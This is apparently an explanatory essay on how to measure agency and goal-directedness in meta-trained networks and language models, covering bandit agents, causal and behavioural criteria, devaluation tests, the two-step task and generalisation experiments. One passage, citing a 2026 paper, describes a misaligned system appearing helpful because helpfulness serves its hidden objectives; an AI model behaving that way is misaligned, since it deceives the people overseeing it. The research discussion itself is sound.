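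The definition also does not specify how widely a system must adapt. The formal proof assumes an optimal response to every change, but the bandit counter often settles on the worse arm when the arms pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The counter even fails the test for a decision, because its behaviour responds to the payoffs even when its choices have no effect on them. If both arms pay with probability 0.9, it eventually pulls the same arm every time, and in 90% of cases that is arm 1. If both pay with probability 0.1, it keeps losing and switching, and divides its pulls about evenly between them.

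An ideal agent that knew the arms were equal would stay with the same arm in both situations. Gamblers who change slot machines after a run of losses would fail in the same way as the counter, so applying the criterion strictly would also exclude much human behaviour. It is more useful to call a system an agent with respect to a certain range of changes. The counter is an agent with respect to swapping payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2.

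### Seeking a high signal or a low one

Kenton and colleagues' method detects any change in the decision rule, whatever its direction. A mouse that avoids cheese goes left when the cheese is usually on the right, and right when it is usually on the left. Its rule responds to the same mechanisms as that of a mouse that wants cheese, so the method produces the same diagram for both. It also produces the same diagram for the original bandit agent and the agent from the inverted-signal example, which settles on the arm that delivers 0s.

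Defenders of the method can fairly reply that the second mouse's utility is the absence of cheese, because agents are assumed to maximise their utility. But the experimenter has to infer this from the direction the mouse moved, not from the fact that it adapted. Miehling and colleagues' third condition requires adaptation to maintain or improve performance toward the objective. They can include direction in this condition because they take the objective as given.

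The method reveals more about which variable the agent responds to. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the reward signal no longer depends on the payment. The counter then no longer responds to changes in which arm pays, but it still responds to changes in the signal. The payment therefore looks like a means, and the signal is the better candidate for the utility.

This inference has a weakness, because Kenton and colleagues intend agents to be aware of such interventions, and the counter cannot be told that its signal is broken. A system that valued the payments but could learn about them only through the signal would behave the same way.

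### Judging agency by behaviour alone

An older approach avoids the question of which mapping is the policy by asking only how best to describe what a system does. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg develop the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. They compare two kinds of description. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent acts to achieve a goal, perhaps with some errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

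$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together assign to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the probability from the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds still clearly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. They strongly favoured a device when it ran in circles, and when it moved randomly, the probability of a device was 92%.

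Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge list of weights needed to describe it mechanically. A network that adapts while its weights stay frozen raises no special problem for this approach, because they define policies over whole histories and let agents learn about their environment.

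The comparison is close for the bandit counter, as it is for the thermostat. "Maximise expected payments, given that the task is A or B" and "add or subtract 1 and check the sign" are both short, and both predict nearly every pull. They differ at $n = 0$, where Orseau and colleagues' error-free agent chooses at random between equally good arms. The counter always pulls arm 1 there, and each such pull doubles the odds that the counter is a device rather than an agent. In a long episode this happens only $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times on average, so more data soon stops helping. The result therefore also depends on how simple each description is for the observer. Someone who did not already know about tasks A and B would have to add them to the goal-based description, which would make it longer.

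Kenton and colleagues object that citing a goal can hardly shorten the description of behaviour that was already very simple to describe. They also point out that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may misclassify the pipe-blocking rock as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they measure goal-directedness by degree. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, expresses how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a utility $U$ than by tossing a coin. For a policy $\pi$, it is

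$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what it observes before each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. MacDermott and colleagues build the set $\Pi_U$ by finding the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of expected utility. The set therefore includes policies that pursue $U$ poorly as well as perfect ones, and the measure uses whichever policy predicts the system best.

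In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

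MacDermott and colleagues do not apply the measure to a learned update rule, but it is easy to calculate for the bandit. Let $U$ be the total payment. On the training tasks, the best predictor is the optimal policy with random choices at ties, which predicts every pull perfectly except the roughly 1.7 made at $n = 0$. The counter therefore scores about 68 out of a possible 69.3 over 100 pulls. On arms paying 0.6 and 0.9, the counter settles on the better arm in only 64% of episodes, and the best predictor can do little better than assign that arm a probability of 0.64 on each pull.

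| Agent | Arms | Long-run score per pull |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit counter | Training tasks | 0.69 |
| Agent that prefers the worse arm | Training tasks | 0.69 |
| Bandit counter, ties to arm 1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Bandit counter, ties to arm 2 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.53 |

The agent that prefers the worse arm scores as high as the counter because minimising a utility is as far from chance as maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when a policy earns less than random choice would. The measure would then distinguish seeking a high signal from seeking a low one, whereas Kenton and colleagues' diagram does not.

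The low scores on the new arms are harder to interpret. The same frozen mapping goes from nearly maximal goal-directedness to almost none, and a tie rule that made no difference in meta-training changes the new score more than tenfold. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure applies only to the conditions in which the system is tested. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, or an understanding of the network's internal algorithm, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in a single setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to look beyond behaviour. A system with misaligned objectives may still appear helpful because helpfulness serves those objectives, so success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable.

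### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because a score only shows how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it. Their strongest argument concerns how precisely we specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can keep adding conditions to each goal. Similarly, "collect payments" and "collect payments from an arm that pays 0.8" describe the bandit counter equally well in training.

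They also offer cases meant as counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as goal-directed as anything else. But every strategy then scores zero, which is reasonable for a score that MacDermott and colleagues interpret as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, since nothing the mouse does could affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in a grid world, where an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal grew from one square to four, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying.

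Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help, because very different internal states can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about adapting agents, since the networks only sorted data points. The weights might also contain information that this kind of classifier missed, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result.

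The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a chosen framework and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, it is a matter of fact. Kenton and colleagues similarly call a choice of variables a frame. Once a modeller fixes the variables, the utility and the arms, the counter's score follows by calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

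However, physicists have rules for converting a speed between frames, and nobody has a comparable rule for goals. If one modeller treats the history as part of the network's input and another treats it as shaping the policy, they can agree about every pull the network would make and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Experiments can rule out particular descriptions of a system's goal, as the arms paying 0.6 and 0.9 did for the counter, but many narrower goals still fit all its behaviour so far.

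## Goal-directed action, habit and the computations found in adapting networks

Animal psychologists have faced a similar problem. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing produces it, or because past rewards have made it press whenever it sees the lever. While the food keeps coming, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that an action is goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge of what the action produces and on what that outcome is worth to the animal now. A habit depends on neither, because a familiar cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires behaviour to change when its consequences do, and Dickinson and Balleine's criterion also requires that change to come from knowledge of the outcome.

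### Devaluation and degradation in rats

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on the outcome's current value. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, cites Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments among the key early work. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat until it is full. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a harsher method of pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride so that the rat comes to dislike it. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no food comes. The food must be withheld at this stage because a rat that received it after each press could learn to stop pressing even if it hadn't known beforehand what pressing would bring.

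After moderate training, rats press less once the food has lost its value, but after extensive training they often keep pressing. The same action can apparently begin as goal-directed and become a habit. Long training has a less reliable effect in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, mention that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining and failed each time.

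Contingency degradation tests the other part of the criterion. The food keeps its value, but the experimenter also delivers it when the rat has not pressed, until

$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

falls to zero. Food still follows presses as often as before, so a process that only strengthens rewarded actions has no reason to weaken. A rat that knows what its pressing achieves should press less, since pressing now achieves nothing.

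### The same tests for a frozen network

A devaluation test is impossible in Dark Room, because the only outcome there is the reward signal. The test needs an outcome that the network can recognise separately from its value.

Suppose a network adapts to rooms with two levers that each deliver a different fruit. In one room, lever 1 gives apples with a reward signal of 1, and lever 2 gives oranges with a reward signal of 0.8. The network tries both levers and settles on lever 1. The experimenter then takes the levers away, gives the network several apples with a reward signal of 0, and brings the levers back.

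One possible learned rule averages the rewards that followed each lever. Those averages are still 1 and 0.8, because no press has gone unrewarded, so the network chooses lever 1. Another rule stores which fruit comes from which lever and combines this with the fruit's latest value:

$$V(\text{lever}) = \sum_{\text{fruit}} P(\text{fruit} \mid \text{lever}) \times v(\text{fruit}).$$

This gives 0 for lever 1 and 0.8 for lever 2, so the network switches to lever 2. Both networks execute a learned update rule, but only the second meets the criterion for goal-directed action.

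Unlike a rat, a network can be copied together with its history. An experimenter can make a thousand copies and record only each one's first choice, which measures the network's preference before any feedback arrives. A longer test would be harder to interpret, because a reward input of 0 would count as evidence against the lever, and a blank input might be something the network never received in meta-training.

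The results would still depend on the meta-training distribution. If every fruit kept its value during each training episode, a worthless apple would be as unfamiliar to the network as the 0.6 and 0.9 arms were to the bandit counter, so failure would be weak evidence that the network has no goals. If meta-training included many devaluations, the network might pass by memorising a response to each combination of lever and fruit. A fairer test would include devaluations in meta-training but hold out some fruits and pairings for the final test. If the network then switched levers on its first choice with an unfamiliar fruit, that would favour a goal over a rule that repeats rewarded actions.

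Contingency degradation is less informative for these networks, because a rule can pass the test while storing nothing about what each action produces except the reward. Suppose each press incurs a penalty of 0.1 and brings a reward of 1 half the time, while waiting brings nothing. Pressing is worth 0.4 on average. If the experimenter also starts giving a reward of 1 for half of the waits, waiting is worth 0.5 and the network should stop pressing. A rule that only strengthens rewarded presses would fail, but one that keeps separate averages for pressing and waiting would pass after a few waits.

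Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for an AI agent, though they have not run it. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. Their agent learns the responses through changes to its weights, whereas an agent with frozen weights would have to learn them in context. They warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little. They would therefore also switch off the pathway from cue to response inside the agent. If a strong habit had kept the agent responding, it should become sensitive to the outcome's value again. If the agent had only a poor record of which response earns which outcome, switching off the pathway should not help. The method requires an agent in which researchers can distinguish the cue-response pathway from the record of outcomes.

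Language models raise a further difficulty. If the prompt states that apples are now worthless, the model can respond correctly by extrapolating from its training text, which contains many accounts of people giving up worthless things. Schulz and Scheuber suggest that extrapolating from this text may even produce the pattern expected from habits, since the text describes habits too.

### The two-step task

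Researchers often restate the psychologists' distinction in terms of reinforcement learning. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, a study of macaques, equates goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning. A model-based learner chooses actions using knowledge of the states they lead to, while a model-free learner stores only how well each action has turned out.

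The two-step task is meant to separate goal-directed action from habit. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) used a version in which each trial begins with a choice between actions A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to state S2 with probability 0.2, and A2 has the opposite probabilities. Each state then gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time.

The informative trials are those with an uncommon transition. Suppose a player values both states at 0.5, chooses A1, lands unexpectedly in S2 and receives a reward. A model-free learner raises its value for A1, the action it took, and will tend to repeat it. A model-based learner raises its value for S2 instead, say to 0.6, and works out what each action is now worth:

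$$Q(A1) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.52, \qquad Q(A2) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58.$$

It therefore switches to A2, although A1 has just led to a reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this task with a model-free algorithm, froze its weights and then tested it. In all eight training runs it showed the model-based pattern, as rats and people typically do. The network also estimates how much reward to expect, so Wang and colleagues could calculate its prediction errors, the differences between the estimated and actual reward. In the one network they analysed this way, a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors and a model-free algorithm for practically none.

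An algorithm that only strengthened successful behaviour produced a network that does not simply repeat whatever was last rewarded. The training method is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the network's behaviour is habitual.

### A sophisticated habit

Akam, Costa and Dayan had already shown in 2015 that the model-based pattern does not require planning. If one state is good and the other bad, and they occasionally swap, a player can estimate which is currently good and follow a fixed rule of choosing A1 when S1 is good and A2 when S2 is good. Past reward could have established both responses, as it establishes any habit, so the player never has to consider where an action leads.

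The bandit counter could keep this estimate if S1 and S2 replaced the two arms and old trials counted for less. The player would choose A1 when the counter is positive and A2 when it is negative. The table shows which way a single trial pushes the next choice when the player had no clear preference beforehand.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | Tracker of the hidden state |
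|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues examined how trials up to five back influenced the network's choices. They found a pattern like one seen in rats, and they say it rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. For instance, a rule that uses only the last trial could not produce it. But a running estimate of the hidden state also uses several past trials, so this analysis does not by itself exclude the sophisticated habit.

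Another simulation by Wang and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible, because the same kind of network tracked a hidden state in a closely related task. Only one of two targets gave a reward at any time, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. The network's activity formed clusters according to which target was currently rewarded, and it changed cluster abruptly after a swap. After experience with one target, the network also revised its reward prediction for the other.

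Li and Mattar (2022) compared the explanations directly in the conference abstract *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of models to the choices. Model-based and hidden-state models fitted best overall, but only the hidden-state model predicted choice probabilities consistent with the networks' from trial to trial. The networks moved closer to that model with more training. The Bayesian account of meta-training would predict this in tasks where the two states' values always swap together, because a player then loses information by estimating them separately.

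Animals may also adapt by inference while some of their neural connections stay unchanged. *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* reports that mice trained on repeated reversals of an odour task learned to infer values quickly, without depending on changes to synapses in the basolateral amygdala. Mice trained on a stable version of the task did rely on that brain region.

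A further experiment could separate the planner from the sophisticated habit. While S2 is the good state, the experimenter shows the network, without any rewards, that A1 now usually leads to S2. A planner should then choose A1, while the habit would still produce A2. Meta-training would have to include changing transitions, because otherwise the network would not have been trained to track them. Under the psychologists' criterion, the original two-step result is weaker evidence of a goal than it first appears, since it can arise without knowledge of what each action produces.

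### A map of the room and a tag on the path

Researchers can also look inside the network for the knowledge that the criterion requires. In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan used Lee and colleagues' method to train small transformers on records of exploration. One set of tasks used a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward. A random list of ten numbers represented each square, and the lists were new in every test room, so unlike in Dark Room, the network could not read its coordinates directly. The other set used branching mazes, and the networks were tested on a full tree with 127 positions.

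The transformer was compared with Q-learning, a standard model-free method that stores a value for each action in each state. Q-learning was trained repeatedly on the same records until it stopped improving. In the grid, the transformer scored close to the maximum once its record contained a single reward, and Q-learning did much worse. In the mazes, Q-learning matched the transformer when starting from positions that appeared in the record before a reward. It did worse from positions that appeared only after the last reward, because it spreads value backwards along recorded moves and no recorded path led from those positions to the reward. The transformer could apparently infer how to reverse a move in its record.

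The shortcuts are even harder to explain as repetition. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of test runs, often through squares absent from the record. Random choices would have produced a shortcut in 2% of runs. No reward in that room had followed those moves, so a rule that repeats rewarded actions could not have selected them.

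Evidence from inside the network suggests that it does not plan a route. A planner has to retrieve the intermediate steps when it chooses, but the network still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to its memories of positions along the route. It also did not seem to follow stored values. In the mazes, the researchers could decode a position's value from the network's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the whole journey.

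In the grid, the network appears to build a map from its record, calculate the angle from its current square to the reward, and move in that direction. Performance fell when Fang and Rajan blocked the middle layer's access to memories of squares near the current position or the reward. The map hardly depended on whether the record contained a reward, so the network's representation of the grid is at least partly separate from its representation of where to go.

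In the mazes, the network uses a different strategy. The best action is to go back toward the root, except at the six positions on the path from the root to the reward. The network marks its memories of that path as it processes the record. To choose an action, it checks whether its current position is marked, and goes back if it isn't. It does much of the computation before the choice, which then needs only a quick lookup.

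The grid network nearly meets the first part of the psychologists' criterion, because a representation of where the reward is helps determine its move. The maze network is harder to classify. Its marks depend on the reward's location, but at the moment of choice they work much like cues that trigger a response. Devaluing the reward after exploration would show whether later information can override the marks. If it can't, the network follows its route out of habit, even though it used information about the outcome to prepare that route.

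### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from this signal. Gershman's agent uses the same kind of prediction error to choose its goals, but here it is calculated for each action in each state.

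In one experiment, researchers told a large Llama model to maximise reward in a two-step task with deterministic transitions. It often found the best policy within 30 episodes, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a learner that valued only immediate reward, and far better than a model that repeated frequent actions.

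To search the model's activity, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activity as a combination of a few features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Switching it off made Llama earn less and behave less like Q-learning, while switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not reduce the resemblance to Q-learning. The intervention matters more than the correlation because it shows that Llama was using the feature.

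Treating this signal as a goal would be a mistake, because Q-learning is the standard formal model of habit. An agent with only stored action values would keep choosing lever 1 after the apples became worthless. But the behavioural comparison on this task did not include a planner, so it does not show that Llama was acting from habit either. The third experiment had no rewards. Llama had to predict the next item in a walk through a network of connected items, and again a feature resembled temporal-difference errors. Switching it off reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. Llama therefore uses the same kind of computation both to earn reward and to predict a sequence.

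Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders were specific to each task, that others should repeat the work on different models, and that they had not traced the circuit that computes the error. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead built a value estimate into their network. The network predicts its future reward and writes the prediction into its own context, which made its adaptation steadier than Algorithm Distillation's in several environments. An experimenter could alter this prediction and observe the next action. But the estimate is trained on the average return of the policy that produced the data, so it mostly indicates how well the agent is doing and gives little information about which outcome it is pursuing.

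### Optimistic learning

An earlier group of experiments inferred learning signals from behaviour alone. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2, an early language model from Anthropic, choose repeatedly between slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They fitted a model in which the value $V$ of a machine moves toward each result $r$:

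$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

with separate learning rates $\alpha$ for results above and below expectation. The fitted rates were 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. With those rates, a win would raise a machine's value from 0.25 to about 0.47, and a loss would lower it only to 0.23. Seven other language models of the time showed a similar asymmetry.

The bias reversed when Claude learned what the machines it had not chosen would have paid. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the choice to someone else. People show the same three patterns, and so did small transformers that Schubert and colleagues meta-trained to earn as much as possible in such tasks. These networks earned more than either people or Claude, so the bias may be a good way to learn in these tasks. In a person we might call it an attachment to one's own decisions, but it is poor evidence that the system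 has a stake in being right.

Schubert and colleagues caution that the learning rates are parameters of the model fitted to Claude's choices, and that some other process inside Claude could have produced the same choices. They suggest disabling the neurons that encode disappointing results to see whether the optimism grows. Demircan and colleagues carried out a similar intervention on a different signal.

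### What a complete mechanism would settle

Suppose researchers could trace every step in a network that passed the devaluation test with unfamiliar fruits. They might find where it stores which fruit each lever gives and where it stores each fruit's current value. Changing a lever's stored fruit from "apple" to "orange", or a fruit's stored value from 0 to 1, might then change the network's choice of lever as the formula predicts. It would then be hard to deny that the network represents outcomes and uses them to choose its actions.

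Dickinson and Balleine's criterion would then classify its choice as goal-directed. Someone could accept every detail of the mechanism and still refuse to call it a goal if they think that an agent must also be able to revise its goals, or that a goal must matter to the agent in some way that a stored number cannot.

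## How far adaptation reaches beyond the training tasks

Researchers have traced mechanisms in only a few small networks, so much of the evidence about what adapting agents pursue comes from tasks outside their training. If an agent pursues reward itself, it should keep improving on unfamiliar tasks, because there is still reward to get. If it runs a rule fitted to the meta-training tasks, it should fail in ways that can be predicted from that rule. For example, a conditional model trained on goals to the north and east would keep searching there when the goal was in the south.

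Success and failure on new tasks can both mislead about whether an agent has a goal. An agent with a goal may fail because it lacks the skill. A chess master playing a first game of Go wants to win but will probably lose. A broad rule may also succeed without a goal. Thompson sampling learns to favour the better arm of a two-armed bandit whatever the arms' payout rates, yet few people would say that it wants the reward. Success on new tasks therefore mostly measures how broad a rule is. Failure is more informative when the agent has the skills the new task requires but uses them for something else.

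### Four kinds of change

A task can differ from the training tasks in its dynamics (how actions affect the surroundings), the location of its goal, its type, or the meaning of its reward signal.

| Change | Example | How a fitted rule would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A new wind pushes the agent sideways | It steers as if the wind were a familiar one |
| Goal location | The goal is in a region where training never put one | It searches only the familiar regions |
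| Type of task | A code-breaking game follows training on card games | It applies methods that suit card games |
| Meaning of the signal | Low numbers now mark success | It keeps seeking high numbers |

A changed signal is a special case because an agent that pursued the signal for its own sake would also keep seeking high numbers. Only an agent that used the signal as evidence of something else would have a reason to change its behavior.

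*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) varied dynamics and rewards separately. Its agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid in which each cell gives a different reward, and it does best by finding the cell with the highest reward and staying there. The agent can't see its true position because a hidden scramble relabels the cells. When it crosses a border, its observed position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid. A new scramble changes the dynamics as the agent experiences them, and a new set of rewards moves the goal.

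Agents trained with a variant of Duan and colleagues' method performed better on unseen tasks when their training included more environments or more reward functions. The performance gap between training and test tasks closed only when training included a diverse mixture of both. An agent trained in many environments but with few reward functions did not learn to follow rewards in general.

### The number of training tasks

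Variety can broaden a learned rule even when there is no reward at all. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers noisy examples of a linear relation, $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and had them predict $y$ for a new $x$. Each training sequence used a value of $w$ from a fixed list of $M$ tasks. The best prediction for tasks on the list uses a weighted average of the listed values,

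$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k (y_k - w_i \cdot x_k)^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k (y_k - w_i \cdot x_k)^2\right)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A predictor that allows for any $w$, with values near zero more likely, uses ridge regression instead:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

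Suppose the list contains only the slopes −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the network receives 16 examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$. The first formula gives a slope of almost exactly 1, the value on the list closest to 3. The second gives $48/16.25 \approx 2.95$.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved as if only those tasks existed. Above a threshold number of tasks, they behaved much like ridge regression and could handle relations they had not been trained on. They had learned a broader rule than their training objective required, and it departed from the Bayesian ideal for their training distribution, because a predictor that used the list of training tasks would still have done slightly better on those tasks. Kirsch and colleagues' image classifiers similarly shifted from memorising to general learning when they had thousands of training tasks. Neither kind of network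 acts for reward, so neither shift is a reason to attribute a goal.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which acts for reward, and tested how variety in training affects it. The agent trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that generates tasks with many different goals, rules and layouts. The training favoured tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability. On held-out tasks, the agent improved over a few attempts, about as fast as human players. Moeini and colleagues report that generalisation to unfamiliar tasks improved with larger models, longer training and more diverse experience.

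However, the Adaptive Agent received a description of its goal in each task. The designers could hide the rules for how objects affected one another, so the agent often had to discover how to reach the goal, but it didn't have to infer the goal from reward. Its success is strong evidence that it could adapt broadly, but much weaker evidence that it aimed at reward itself.

### New rewards for familiar skills

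Other experiments by Grigsby and colleagues come closer to testing the aim. In one, the agent is a point that moves across a plane towards an invisible goal while a hidden wind pushes it. Training included winds in all directions, but never a goal in the upper-left quadrant. The reward at a distance $d$ from the goal is $e^{-d}$, with an extra 1 on arrival. The agent starts one unit from the goal, where the reward is 0.37. The reward is 0.61 half a unit closer and 0.22 half a unit farther away.

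The agent can therefore tell from the reward which way to go, and moving up and to the left takes no more skill than moving in any other direction. Yet a conventionally meta-trained agent did far worse than MetaBFM, Grigsby and colleagues' agent, on goals in the excluded quadrant, although the two were nearly equal in the other three. We would expect this result if the conventional agent had learned a rule fitted to those three quadrants.

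Another experiment used a simulated two-legged walker, with 10,000 different bodies in training but always the same reward for walking forward. A conventional meta-trained agent adapted to new bodies and to closely related rewards, such as one for running, but not to rewards for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch.

The agent failed to adapt when it was rewarded for walking backward. If the body stays upright, this reward is 0 for walking forward at 1 metre per second, 0.5 for standing still and 1 for walking backward at 1 metre per second, so even an agent that could not walk backward would have earned more by slowing down. But the reward function had been the same for every body in training, so the agent had never needed the reward signal to find out what to do. Its failure shows that it had not learned a general rule of making the reward input high. It does not show whether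 training with many different rewards would produce such a rule.

MetaBFM can adapt to new rewards because it has a separate way to use them. Much of its training needs no rewards. It learns a set of features $\phi(s)$ that describe each state $s$, and it learns how to act for many possible weightings $z$ of those features. When it meets a new reward, it looks for the weights that best explain the rewards so far,

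$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2,$$

and then acts as it learned to act for those weights. The test version also adds some randomness to $z$, so that the agent explores.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the walker stays upright and its only features are a constant and its forward speed $v$. It receives a reward of 0 at $v=1$ and 0.5 at $v=0$. Fitting the weights to these rewards gives a predicted reward of $0.5 - 0.5v$, which is 1 at $v=-1$. The agent can therefore work out that walking backward gives the most reward before trying it. In the wind task, MetaBFM kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training had used only three at a time.

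The researchers wrote the procedure for fitting $z$, so in this mode the network does not use a learned rule to interpret reward. The agent adapts broadly partly because the researchers designed it to always maximise whatever function fits the rewards.

### Separating direction from skill

MetaBFM has another mode, in which it follows rewards as a conventional meta-trained agent does. Two input settings select the mode. Both modes use the same weights, so a skill that appears in only one of them must still be present in the network.

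Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 45 families of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening doors and pressing buttons, and tested it on five others, where it failed in both modes. This failure is little evidence about its aim, since it may have lacked the skills to perform the new manipulations.

They then set a simpler objective in all 50 environments, moving the gripper to a hidden point. The reward rose steadily as the gripper came closer, with a bonus for arriving. They placed the targets only near positions the gripper had already visited while exploring the same environment. The agent kept improving over many episodes in the mode that fits $z$, but its success stayed near chance in the reward-following mode.

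This is better evidence than most failures on new tasks, because the network could move the gripper to these points and the reward indicated where they were. In its reward-following mode, the network still did not use the reward to reach them. If "pursuing reward" means doing what raises an unfamiliar reward when the agent has the skill to do it, the network wasn't pursuing reward in that mode. But the experiment used a single training run, so others should repeat it before anyone relies heavily on it.

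### New types of task

Language models can adapt to a new type of task more easily, partly because someone can describe the task to them. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. Their method, ORBIT, had the model attempt the same instance of a game three times with the full record in its prompt, and rewarded the total number of successes.

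With its weights frozen, the model played 256 instances of each of two games it had not trained on. In Maze, it must find a path to the goal but is shown only the four neighbouring squares. In Mastermind, it must guess a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, and after each guess it is told how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter version's success rate on the third attempt.

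| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Same games, one attempt at a time | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Training on single attempts used the same games, so the gain on Mastermind must come from training across attempts. The two methods differ less on exploration in Maze. After a failed first attempt, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single attempts and 1.64 for the original model.

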